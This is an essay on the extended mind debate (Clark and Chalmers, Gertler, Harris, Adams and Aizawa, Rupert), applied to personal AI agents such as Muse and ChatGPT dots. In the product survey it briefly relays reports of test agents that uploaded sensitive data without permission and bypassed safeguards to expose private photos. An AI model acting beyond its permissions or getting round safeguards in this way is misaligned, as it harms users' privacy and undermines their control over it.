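# Whether a personal AI agent can become part of its principal's extended self

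## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person, using that person's accounts. A typical example is Muse, which Meta released in the United States in September 2026 and in the United Kingdom two months later. Users can connect it to an email account, a calendar and various shops. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse can then sort the inbox, send email, book travel, fill in forms, buy things and negotiate over a refund. It stores what the user tells it and draws on details the user mentioned only once. It keeps working after the user closes the app, but waits for the user's approval before sending an email or making a purchase.

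In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory, and they argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Their general claim, that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, is called the extended mind thesis. An agent like Muse raises a harder question because it writes to people and spends money, while a notebook only holds information until someone reads it. Could such an agent become part of the person it acts for, so that its acts extend that person's agency, or does it remain something separate that acts in the person's place?

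### What the products can do

Muse is one of several such agents. Harsh Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* describes Google's Gemini Spark, which works in the background across Gmail, Calendar and Google's document tools. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that a research preview of Claude Duet, a proactive agent, opened on October 21. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced always-on agents called dots on September 29. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. These are no longer niche products. The Week's *Muse* puts downloads of Meta's app at 11 million in the United States and Canada by the time it launched in Britain.

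Personal agents differ from the chatbots of a few years ago mostly in that they start tasks without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the wider release of December 2026, gives an example. A dot detects, unprompted, that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

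According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users can limit the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read mail but not send any, and can inspect a record of everything it has done and plans to do. A second program, Sentinel, stands between Muse and the internet. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, as reported in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A permission can cover a single transaction, or one service for a set period.

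None of this works perfectly. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a columnist running a two-week trial asked both Muse and a dot to book a table at a twelve-seat restaurant in Oakland. Both failed repeatedly before the dot reached the confirmation screen. Other failures are more worrying. Gulf News' *Meta’s new AI can read your emails, spend your money* relays a Reuters report on Meta's internal testing, in which employees described one agent that uploaded sensitive information without permission and another that bypassed safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos.

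### The terms

The word "agent" is ambiguous. In philosophy, an agent is anything that acts. In law, it is someone with authority to act for someone else, and in software, it is a program that uses tools to complete tasks. "Delegate" is a less ambiguous word for the software.

A principal is the person an agent acts for. Joan, who has told her software to get $300 back on a television, is a principal. An AI delegate is an AI agent that acts in the world for one principal, with some freedom in how it does so. Joan's software is a delegate because it chooses how to word the refund request and when to send it, whereas a calculator that worked out the sum would not be one.

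A mind is the states and processes with which someone perceives, remembers, reasons and decides. Joan's memory of what she paid is part of her mind. Agency is the capacity to act on one's own aims, and Joan exercises hers when she decides that $300 is worth the effort and files a claim. The self is the person who has the mind and performs the acts, and who remains the same person over time. The Joan who bought the television in October is the same person who wants the money back in November. Philosophers dispute all of these definitions, and in particular whether software has any agency of its own, which calling it a delegate does not settle.

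An extended self is a person understood as a system that includes some resources outside the body. Extended agency is the claim that outside resources can be parts of what acts when a person acts. Mind and agency are worth keeping apart because a single product may bear on them differently. Muse keeps a "memory" file, a text that its user can open. Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* describes it as a summary of past events, notes and discussions. The file is something like a notebook, and if it extends anything, it extends Joan's mind. The part of Muse that emails the shop is more like a secretary. Someone could accept the file as part of Joan and reject the rest, so "Is Muse part of her?" may well be too coarse to have one answer.

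### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question of constitution is whether the delegate is part of what the person consists of. The question of attribution is whether the delegate's acts count as the person's, which includes whether a purchase binds her, whether she is to blame for a harm, and whether she is the author of a message. The question of experience is whether the acts feel like her own. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects.

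The answers can differ even in ordinary cases that don't involve AI. When a doctor taps Joan's knee, her leg kicks. The leg is part of her, but the kick is not something she did, nor does it feel like it. That night, while she is asleep, her solicitor accepts an offer on her behalf. The acceptance is hers, though the solicitor is not part of her and she had no sense of accepting it. Her young nephew, holding an unplugged games controller, is sure he is steering the car on the screen, though he has no control over it.

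Personal agents have begun to produce splits of the same kind. Resy, an American restaurant-booking service, does not permit unapproved bots. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* cites a CNN report that a New York venture capitalist lost his access after Instinct, a rival to Muse, had pinged the service "hundreds of times every hour of the day" for him. Resy held the man to what his software did. It did not need a theory of where his mind ends in order to do so, and he is unlikely to have experienced each of those requests as something he was doing. (Whether Resy was being fair to him is a further question, and one that attribution has to face.)

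A small experiment shows a finer division within attribution. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday jobs. Four were internal to the student's own work, such as finding a payment deadline in a folder or checking which file to submit for a grade. In the fifth, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the student first. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, and they rated its success 3.70 out of 5 on average. But their wish that the agent would ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other jobs, and all 20 objected in writing that it had been sent without a check. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should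 have reviewed it first.

By most ordinary standards that last email is the student's own act, because the student ordered it and got it. But the student had not seen the wording and was not content for it to be sent unseen. When a delegate chooses the wording, a person can order an act without endorsing what the delegate actually does. The study supports no more than that. It covered 20 students at one university, for one session each, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email task differed from the other tasks in several ways at once. They call the reaction "delegation regret", but they inferred the regret from written comments rather than measuring it on a scale. They also did not measure the sense of agency, so we don't know whether a student who wanted a preview felt that the sending was her own doing.

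Writers on the subject often move from asking how an AI feels to its user, or how well it knows them, to asking whether it is part of them. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Quiet, My Exoself*, predicts that people will carry an always-on AI that knows them better than they know themselves. He calls it an "exoself", neither the self nor something outside it, and expects its users to feel "amputated" when it is off. They may feel that way, but the feeling alone would not be enough to show that the AI is part of them. Nor would its knowledge of them, since a close friend can predict what someone will do and still be a separate person. Kelly partly concedes this when he includes, among the relationships people might have with an exoself, that of a hired counsellor, who is always present and fully informed but clearly separate from the client.

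### Extension, replacement and the embedded view

Every tool extends its user in the loose sense that she can do more with it. A delegate should be judged by whether the result still reflects her aims and judgement. A resource extends a person's agency when it lets her do more than she could alone while following her own aims and judgement. It replaces her agency when it decides, on some other basis, a matter that was hers to decide.

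An agent can displace its principal's judgement at one step of handling an email and not at another. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer let Muse search his inbox. It found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply, edited it with him and then sent it. Finding the message displaced none of his judgement, because he would not have found it himself, and he and Muse worked on the wording together. If he had let the first draft go out unread, Muse would have determined what he said to his correspondent.

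Requiring approval is not enough to make a delegate an extension of its principal rather than a replacement. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. OpenAI similarly promotes its newer dots as less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. With fewer requests, the principal may consider each one properly, but she also has fewer chances to exercise judgement. Something can also act without supervision and not be a replacement. A monthly standing order carries out the bank customer's decision even if she never looks at the individual payments.

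Even if a delegate extends its principal well, it does not follow that the delegate is part of her. The extended view and the embedded view disagree about whether it is. Suppose Joan has forgotten what she paid for the television and looks it up in her delegate's memory file. On the extended view, if the file plays the right role in her life, Joan and the file together form the system that does the remembering. On the embedded view, outside things help the mind causally without being parts of it, so Joan has consulted a convenient record outside her mind. The same question arises for action. Either Joan and her delegate together form the system that claims the refund, or Joan gets the refund with the help of something that is not part of her.

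Both sides agree that Joan relies on the file and would be lost without it, and they expect her to behave in the same way, so watching her will not settle the matter. They differ only over how to describe her relation to the file. The philosopher Vincent Müller has concluded from disagreements of this kind that the dispute is merely verbal, a matter of what the word "mental" covers. Defenders of either view can reply that the description has consequences. If the file is part of Joan, then a company that wipes it has done something nearer to injuring her than to losing her property.

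### What changes from case to case

A notebook, a secretary and a shopping agent differ in too many ways for a conclusion about one to apply to the others, and four of these differences matter most.

One question is whether the resource is passive. A notebook contains what its owner wrote in it, whereas Muse writes its own memory file, so the user may read even this notebook-like part of the product without having written it.

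Another is whether the resource has aims of its own. A human secretary plainly does. Software has aims at least in a thin sense when it selects actions because they score better on some measure, and the worry about delegates that shop is that this measure may not be the principal's. Muse also has a "soul" file that sets its personality and attitudes, and Wallpaper* found that it includes the instruction to "have opinions". The people behind the software have aims too. The Week reports that Meta's long-term plan is to take a small fee on everything people buy through Muse. This is not evidence that Muse steers anyone's purchases, but it gives Meta an interest in what people do with Muse that a notebook maker doesn't have in what its customers write down.

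The cases also differ in whether the resource acts unsupervised. A pencil does nothing unless someone is holding it, and a person using a navigation app still does the driving, but a delegate may act while its principal is asleep.

The last question is who controls the agent. Joan can tell Muse to forget a fact, change its access to her mail or disconnect a shop. She shares that control with Meta, which supplies the model and runs the computer her copy of Muse operates on, and with Sentinel, which can block an action before she hears of it. Outsiders can also limit what Muse does. On September 20, 2026, Amazon blocked Muse from its site, citing its terms of service, and Muse could no longer shop there for its users, whatever permissions they had given it.

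## Otto's notebook: the original argument for an extended mind and self

The original argument for the extended mind, in Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998), begins with Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling shapes to fit gaps at the bottom of the screen. A player can picture a shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. The paper cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's finding that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button just to find out whether a shape would fit. They called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help with thinking. Putting cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because the builder only wants the hole filled.

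Clark and Chalmers add an imaginary player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would accept that the implant is part of how she thinks. But the button does the same job, and the one obvious difference is that it is outside the player's head. Treating the button differently for that reason assumes that minds stop at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

This reasoning leads to the parity principle. Under this principle, something outside a person working on a task is part of her thinking if it does a job that everyone would call part of her thinking had it happened in her head. The principle alone can't show that anybody's mind extends, because someone still has to find an outside process that does such a job. *Extended mind, functionalism and personal identity* (Milojevic, 2018) points out that the principle also doesn't specify how closely the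 outside process must resemble the inside one. Robert Rupert, among other critics, argues that human memory has quirks no notebook shares, such as limited storage and better recall of recent items. Mark Sprevak replies to those who would ignore these quirks that such a loose match would count far too many things as part of the mind.

Another objection is that a person's real mental powers may be only those she can use anywhere, without equipment. Clark and Chalmers see some merit in this, but they think it supports a requirement that mental resources be reliably available, rather than that they be inside the body. People count on their fingers, and an old-school engineer wore a slide rule on his belt wherever he went. If a resource is generally available when its user needs it, they argue, it is part of what she brings to every problem. Occasional failures need not disqualify it, since brains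 also fail at times, through sleep or drink.

### Inga and Otto

Turning a shape takes a second at most, but beliefs can last for decades, so someone could accept everything so far and still insist that beliefs stay in the head. The story of Inga and Otto is meant to answer that position.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decides to go. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call a belief that a person holds without having it in mind "standing" or "dispositional", and a belief that the person does have in mind "occurrent". Almost all of a person's beliefs at any given moment are standing.

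Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere to write down what he learns and look it up when he needs it. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A standing belief is available when it is relevant and combines with the person's desires to guide action, and Otto's notebook entry does the same for him.

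Clark and Chalmers reject the natural alternative, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook and learned the address when he read it. They object that this adds an unnecessary step to every explanation of what Otto does. Inga went to 53rd Street because she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was there. Nobody adds that she believed her memory held the address, and that it did. Otto's notebook is as constant a feature of his life as memory is of hers, so mentioning it each time is equally redundant.

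This appeal to simplicity has some force, but less than Clark and Chalmers give it. The longer explanation includes Otto's belief about where he keeps addresses, which explains why he reached into his pocket on the way. The shorter one cites only a belief about the museum's address, so it leaves that action unexplained. A defender of the extended mind can grant Otto both beliefs, but then the explanation is no shorter than the one it was supposed to replace.

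The example of Twin Otto supports the same conclusion. Twin Otto once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. Before either man checks his notebook, the two are physically identical from the skin inwards, yet Otto will walk to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. If standing beliefs explain where people go, the two already have different beliefs, and the difference lies in their notebooks.

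The example resembles older ones by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, who argued that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. For example, someone who grew up on a planet whose rivers hold a different liquid that looks like water has thoughts about that liquid, not about water. But she behaves exactly as her double on Earth does, because the external difference lies in the history of her words and doesn't affect what she does next. Otto, however, goes to a particular street because of what is written in his notebook, so Clark and Chalmers call their position active externalism.

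Clark and Chalmers argue that the word "believe" should cover what is written in Otto's notebook, though they don't claim that people ordinarily use it this way. They think the word would then pick out a more unified class of states and be more useful in explanations. This gives some support to Vincent Müller's complaint that the whole dispute is about a word. But there can be good or bad reasons to change how a word is used, and whether theirs are good depends on whether Otto and Inga differ in any way that matters.

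### The four conditions

A theory that puts beliefs in notebooks needs some means of keeping them out of libraries. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. Where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information in it is directly available, without difficulty.
3. On retrieving the information, he automatically endorses it.
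4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark later called these conditions "glue and trust". He and Chalmers never say that the four together are enough for belief or that each is required. They say that the first three "certainly play a crucial role" and that the fourth is arguable, because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The fewer of these features a case has, the less appropriate it is to speak of belief. If the owner of a Filofax often answers "I don't know" without opening it, its contents count less clearly as her beliefs. For most people, the internet does not meet several of the conditions. In intermediate cases, there may be no fact about whether something counts as a belief, or the answer may depend on who is asking and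 why.

Even the third feature, automatic endorsement, has exceptions. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes Dotto, a normal man who never trusts the names that come to him when he sees a face, although they are always right. Dotto surely has the names in his memory. If so, such endorsement can't be necessary for remembering in general, and it would be odd to require it only of notebooks.

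The fourth condition, past endorsement, matters more than its doubtful status suggests. Sprevak imagines a Martian whose memory consists of ink marks inside its head, and who is born with a library of facts it has not yet examined, such as that Alpha Centauri is bigger than the Sun. If the Martian already believes that fact, then by parity a man on Earth believes whatever is in an unopened book on his shelf. Requiring past endorsement rules out the book, but it also rules out the Martian's inborn beliefs, which seemed genuine. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, says that such a requirement can help with "cognitive bloat", the result that people believe everything on Google, and that he would accept whatever bloat remains. The condition is especially important for an AI delegate, because its memory file may hold summaries its principal has never read.

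### Theft, slow access and eyesight

Clark and Chalmers challenge their opponents to find a difference between Otto and Inga that is deeper than location. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also interfere with Inga's brain, or she could drink too much, and these possibilities don't deprive her of her beliefs now. Otto showers without the notebook and can't read it in the dark, but Inga also keeps her beliefs while she is asleep. For Clark and Chalmers, the important thing is that the information is easily available in most situations where it would be useful, and they accept that a notebook its owner often had to do without would be a problem.

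A second possible difference between Inga and Otto is speed. Inga's memory is probably linked to the rest of her thinking by a much faster connection than Otto's notebook is to his. Clark and Chalmers respond with the case of Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose memory works normally except that it is poorly connected to her other mental processes. Lucy retrieves the museum's address less efficiently, but she still believes it. If she needed a psychotherapist's help to recover the address, they would hesitate to call it a belief, but Otto can consult his notebook far more easily than that.

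The difference that has proved hardest to dismiss is that Inga remembers the address, whereas Otto has to see it on a page, as he might see it on a street sign. Clark and Chalmers reply that Otto and his notebook form a single system, so information passing from page to brain moves within the system and is not perceived. They also reply that the visual experience does not matter. The Terminator, the robot in the film of that name, recalls facts by having them displayed across his field of view, and they are still his memories.

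The first reply assumes that the notebook is already part of Otto, which is what the critic denies. Chalmers has since called that reply "something of a stretch" and accepts that Otto plainly sees the notebook. The second reply is reasonable, but it deals only with what remembering is like. Chalmers now considers the critic's objection the strongest one to the thesis. The critic holds that a mind is what happens between perceiving and acting, so anything a person can reach only by perceiving it and acting on it is outside the mind.

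In an example of Clark's, Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage, and an external silicon circuit connected to her brain restores it. Some of the firmest opponents of the extended mind, including Rupert, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, accept that Diva's thinking extends into the circuit, so they don't object to the idea that thinking can happen outside the skull. Katalin Farkas, in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*, argues that most discussions conflate two claims. The first, that a mind's physical basis can lie outside the body, is compatible with many theories of mind. The second is a more contentious claim about what standing states are. Chalmers agrees that the thesis needs restating. In his revised version, things outside a person can partly constitute her mental states because of her sensory and motor interaction with those things.

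His best answer to the objection is to stop treating perception and action as the mind's boundary, even if this conflicts with some ordinary ways of thinking, because the notebook entries explain Otto's behaviour much as other people's beliefs explain theirs. This is defensible, but it retreats from the original claim that all the differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. It accepts that there is a principled difference between them, which a defender has to argue is unimportant.

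### Gertler's alternative

The argument from Otto's notebook to the extended mind needs the premise that standing beliefs are mental states. Almost everyone accepts this premise without comment, but Gertler rejects it in *The Narrow Mind*. In the version she later published, *Overextending the mind?* (2007), she defends a modified form of the parity principle and agrees that the notebook's entries play much the same role as stored memories. One could conclude from this either that the entries are part of Otto's mind or that stored memories are not. Gertler draws the second conclusion, holding that, strictly speaking, only occurrent thoughts and experiences make up a mind.

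One of her reasons is that the notebook entry helps explain where Otto goes only because he reads it and then has the address in mind. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street, whatever the page contained. Once the occurrent belief is fixed, the notebook makes no further difference to where either man goes.

She also constructs a case that seems to meet the four conditions but gives an absurd result. An evil demon puts beliefs directly into Elsa's mind. It never stops, she receives its beliefs without effort, and she cannot help accepting them. She freely gave it control some time ago because she wanted to be rid of unpleasant thoughts and believed the demon was virtuous. If meeting the conditions makes a thing part of someone's mind, the demon is part of Elsa's. Yet when she wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the answer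 seems to be yes.

The case is weaker on the fourth condition than on the others, because Elsa endorsed the demon rather than a particular belief, as Otto did when he endorsed the address. Gertler concedes that Elsa may never have accepted the particular beliefs she receives, but treats her blanket permission as sufficient. Clark and Chalmers could disagree, but only by relying on the one condition they were prepared to drop.

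In another case, Otto has a twin, Ingo, who has the same disease and shares the notebook. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and neither can tell who wrote what. If the entries are beliefs, then a single entry is one belief in two minds. Each twin then has the same access to the other's standing beliefs as to his own, although people normally seem to know their own minds in a way nobody else can. This is not much of a problem for Clark and Chalmers, who already allow that one partner in a very close couple could hold the other's beliefs. Someone who finds shared beliefs implausible will have a further objection to their view.

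In the example closest to a delegate, Otto loads the notebook's contents into a robot and takes it to the museum to remind him where he is going. Gertler argues that if the robot holds Otto's standing beliefs, and standing beliefs can cause behaviour directly, then the robot's movements would seem to be things that Otto does. If the stored information led the robot to hit Otto's knee, even the resulting kick would be his behaviour. A defender of the extended mind can reply that people do not perform everything their beliefs cause. The belief that everyone is staring can make a person blush, and blushing is not an act. Even if a machine holds some of a person's beliefs, we would still need a separate argument to show that its movements are her acts.

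Gertler's own position is counterintuitive, since it implies that someone in a dreamless sleep has no mind at all in her strict sense, and that Inga had no view about the museum until she thought of it. Chalmers replies that if Otto's entries are as mental as ordinary standing beliefs, that is good enough. This is a fair reply to Gertler, who offers no way of excluding the notebook while keeping ordinary memory. Anyone who wants to say that Inga believes and Otto doesn't needs a different argument, such as the perception objection or the charge that the original argument mistakes dependence on a thing for having it as a part.

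### From an extended mind to an extended self

In a single paragraph, Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from the mind to the self. They argue that a person is more than what she is conscious of at the moment, because her standing beliefs are part of who she is. Some of Otto's standing beliefs are outside his body, so Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system of organism and outside resources. They say that avoiding this conclusion would require reducing the self to a bundle of occurrent states, which would threaten its continuity over time.

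Gertler accepts that the self is a bundle of conscious states but denies that this threatens its continuity. Cars from one factory form a unified class because they have a common source, though the factory is not itself a car. Similarly, a lasting organism could unify a series of conscious states without belonging to the series. A simpler way to resist the extended self leaves standing beliefs in the mind. A state can depend on something outside a person and still belong to her alone. Joan's nationality may depend on an entry in a government register, but the nationality is hers and the register is not part of her. Robert Wilson holds a similar view, on which mental states extend but the people who have them do not. Eric Olson concludes that the extended self follows from the extended mind only if thinking beings literally are bundles of mental states.

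Part of the problem is that the paragraph shifts from who Otto is to what he is. Heersmink distinguishes the two in *Varieties of the extended self*: what someone is concerns the kind of thing a person is, while who she is concerns what characterises her, such as her history and convictions. Otto's notes could help make him who he is without being parts of him.

The gap also matters for the extended mind. Kengo Miyazono argues that if the notebook helps to realise the belief about 53rd Street, the belief belongs to the combined system of man and notebook, and nobody has shown that this system is Otto. Milojevic rejects his argument overall but agrees that the claim that the system is Otto needs a separate defence. Without one, the notebook may be part of a new thinker rather than an extension of Otto.

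Harris (2020) argues in *Why the Self Does Not Extend* that no such defence can succeed. He asks what makes someone the same person over time. Before Otto starts using the notebook, there is only Otto the organism. Afterwards there are two candidates for being Otto: the organism, who has a bad memory and reads a notebook, and a hybrid of organism and notebook. Otto's self has extended only if he is the hybrid.

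On an account usually credited to John Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if she remembers the earlier one's experiences. The hybrid plausibly does remember Otto's past, but the account fails in at least two cases. First, a woman of eighty may remember being forty, and at forty may have remembered being ten, but have since forgotten it. The account then implies that she is the same person as the woman of forty, and that the woman of forty is the same person as the child, but that she is not the same person as the child. Second, suppose surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into different bodies and both patients wake up with her memories. The account implies that both patients are her, which is impossible because they are two people.

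Later theories therefore add a condition that there be no branching, meaning that only one later candidate may be continuous with the earlier person. Harris applies it to three of them:

- On the psychological criterion, identity consists in overlapping chains of psychological connections such as memory. The hybrid has these connections to the earlier Otto, but so does the organism.
- On the narrative view, it consists in a continuing life story. Heersmink has used this view to argue that photographs and digital records of a life can be parts of a self, but he grants that a diminished core self would remain without them. Harris replies that the core self is then a second candidate.
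- On the physical criterion, it consists in the survival of enough of the brain. Both candidates have the same brain.

The difficulty arises for every hybrid, not just Otto, because a hybrid contains the organism it grew out of. Harris concludes that no theory of identity can both exclude branching and support the extended self.

The best reply starts from a point that Harris acknowledges in a footnote for the psychological criterion. By the same rule, the organism is not the earlier Otto either, since it too has a rival. Otto would then have stopped existing when he started keeping notes. Nobody stops existing that way, so the rule must give the wrong result here. It was meant for two separate people who can walk off in different directions, whereas the organism and the hybrid share one brain, and the hybrid contains the organism. Suppose that surgeons give Joan a donor's kidney. The rest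 of her body also carries on, with all her memories, but no one infers that it is her rival or that the kidney can't have become part of her, because the rest of her body is most of her. A defender can likewise describe Otto as one person who used to consist of an organism and now consists of an organism and a notebook.

That answers Harris's argument but doesn't show that Otto's self extends. Joan's kidney is part of her because it helps keep her alive, and someone who thinks that people are organisms will say that the notebook is more like a walking stick than a kidney. *Extended Selves and Beast-Machines* allows that some selves extend but denies that satisfying the parity principle is enough. It requires that a technology be anchored in the brain systems by which a person regulates herself. A notebook that Otto merely reads would probably fail that test.

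Harris also considers the reply that Otto is whichever later candidate continues him most closely, and that because his memory is failing, this candidate is the hybrid. He objects that forgetfulness is also part of Otto's psychology, so a hybrid with an excellent memory differs sharply from the earlier Otto in that respect. He admits that this objection is not decisive, and he does not rule out that a theory of this kind could support an extended self in a small range of cases.

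Whether the self extends may matter less than Clark and Chalmers suggest. They expect that interfering with someone's surroundings will sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. Harris thinks this could be true even if no self extends. The hybrid of Otto and his notebook might be the victim of a personal assault, and Otto, who is psychologically continuous with it, would have reason to care intimately about what happens to it.

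## The mathematician's pencil: when depending on a thing falls short of its being part of you

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa don't dispute that Otto would be lost without his notebook, but they deny that this makes it part of his mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they imagine someone asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and they have Andy Clark answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician."

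Two things are coupled when each reliably affects the other. The mathematician moves the pencil, and the marks it leaves guide what she writes next. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and several others of concluding that something is part of a cognitive process, such as thinking or remembering, because it is causally coupled to that process. Adams and Aizawa call this the coupling-constitution fallacy.

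The inference is invalid. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, give the example of a thermostat, where a metal strip bends as the room warms and so controls the air conditioning that cools the room. The strip and the room affect each other, but the bending happens only in the strip.

Adams and Aizawa accept that Diva's thinking extends into her silicon circuit, but they dispute the claim that thinking extends into ordinary tools such as pencils, watches and notebooks. In the University of Delaware's *Prof's book examines where thought begins and ends*, Adams says minds could extend in principle but "they just don't".

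### Clark's reply

Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, answers with a joke of the same form. Why did a neuron in a monkey's visual system think there was a spiral in front of it? Because it was coupled to the monkey. This is just as absurd, but nobody infers that the neuron plays no part in the monkey's seeing. The absurdity comes from treating a part as a thinker. Clark's claim was that the right kind of coupling makes a pencil or a notebook part of something that thinks, not that it makes the object itself think. The four conditions on Otto's notebook were an attempt to specify that kind of coupling.

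Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant that a person and her laptop make up a cognitive system, but they point out that not every part of a system does what the system does. An air-conditioning system contains a thermostat and a compressor, and turning Freon to liquid is not conditioning air. This is true, but it helps Clark at least as much as it helps them. The compressor is part of the air conditioner even though it doesn't cool the room by itself, and Clark claims no more than that about the notebook.

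Clark also argues that his critics must themselves appeal to coupling. Even if only some things are suited by their nature to be parts of a mind, something must still determine which mind, if any, a suitable part belongs to, and Clark finds it hard to see what could do that except some kind of coupling.

The charge of fallacy therefore does not apply to the main argument about Otto, which relied on the job his entries do, not just his connection to them. It does apply to quicker arguments, such as Clark and Chalmers's claim that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of its brain would. Taken alone, that shows only that the part was useful. Aizawa later contended, in the abstract reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), that even the simplest versions of the fallacy are more common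 than defenders of extended cognition realise.

### A mark of the cognitive

If coupling doesn't make something part of a person's thinking, Adams and Aizawa need to explain what does. They say it depends on the nature of the thing, and that we need a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. They admit that psychology has no established theory of this mark, and offer a two-part hypothesis.

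The first part concerns meaning. The word "dog" and a white flag have derived content, because they mean what they do by convention. A thought about a dog doesn't seem to need anyone's agreement to be about a dog, so its content is underived. Adams and Aizawa propose that a process with no underived content is not cognitive, a test that the ink in Otto's notebook fails.

The second part concerns how the process works. Psychologists have measured regularities in human memory and perception. Under Weber's law, for example, the smallest change a person can notice in a stimulus is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Adams and Aizawa think the evidence favours the view that a distinctive family of processes occurs in brains, but not in tools or in brains and tools together.

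In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark argues against the first part using Euler circles, overlapping rings that show how two sets relate. The overlap means what it does by convention, but someone who solves a problem by picturing the circles is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that a circle on paper and a mental image of one need not get their meanings in the same way. People may picture the circles for this purpose only because someone invented them, just as people picture cars only because someone invented cars, but that history doesn't make the mental image's meaning conventional.

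In a better example, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can call up later and read. The pictures contain only conventional writing, yet we would readily count them as part of the Martians' memory. If so, a store of purely derived content can belong to a mind, provided that it feeds into processes whose content is underived. Otto's notebook feeds into such processes whenever he reads it. If Adams and Aizawa replied that the pictures are not cognitive until a Martian reads them, they would have to say much the same about any human memory stored that way. Their first test seems reasonable for a thinker as a whole, but too strict to apply to each of her parts.

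On the second part, Clark suspects that inner processes differ from one another at least as much as they differ from outer ones. Consciously seeing a cup, for example, may involve very different computations from using vision to guide a hand towards it. He suggests that the processes of a mind are united by working together to produce intelligent behaviour, and that a notebook can be part of this.

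### Rupert and the directory operator

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert tests this suggestion against research on memory. He describes experiments in which people learn a list of married couples and are then told that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones because the old pairings interfere. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this trouble, because she could read the answer off the second list.

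In an experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people who made up their own sentences linking pairs of words, such as "cow" and "ball", remembered the pairs better than people who read sentences like "The cow chased the ball". Rupert sees no reason to expect this benefit from a notebook, because an entry is equally easy to read no matter who composed it. He did not test this, but it is hard to imagine a different result. He concludes that inner memory and outer records are different kinds of thing for scientific purposes. He accepts that there are several kinds of inner memory, but argues that they share general patterns of learning and forgetting that notebooks lack.

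This weakens the claim that psychology should study brains and notebooks as one kind of memory. It does less to weaken the claim that Otto has a belief about the museum, because we can explain where people walk without knowing how quickly they learn lists.

Rupert also objects that the mind could spread without limit. Suppose Otto constantly relies on telephone directory assistance, gets through easily and never doubts what the operator tells him. He then seems to meet the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for every listed number in the country, yet it is absurd to say that he already knows them all. Clark argues that Google doesn't qualify because people don't automatically accept what it returns, but that reply doesn't exclude the operator, whose answers Otto does automatically accept.

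The fourth condition would exclude the numbers, since Otto has never consciously endorsed them. But Rupert objects that conscious endorsement happens inside the organism, so requiring it gives the organism special authority over what belongs to the mind. As he acknowledges, Clark and Chalmers can accept this without contradiction, because they need only some parts of the mind to lie outside the organism. Still, giving the organism this authority makes it more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of him.

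This is the embedded view, which Rupert illustrates with an example. A man wants to speak to a woman, the only other person in the room. He could compare everything in the room with a detailed memory of her face, but it is much easier to look for the only other thing that moves. We can't explain how he finds her so quickly without mentioning how the room is arranged, but the room does no thinking. Rupert adds that a historian must know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

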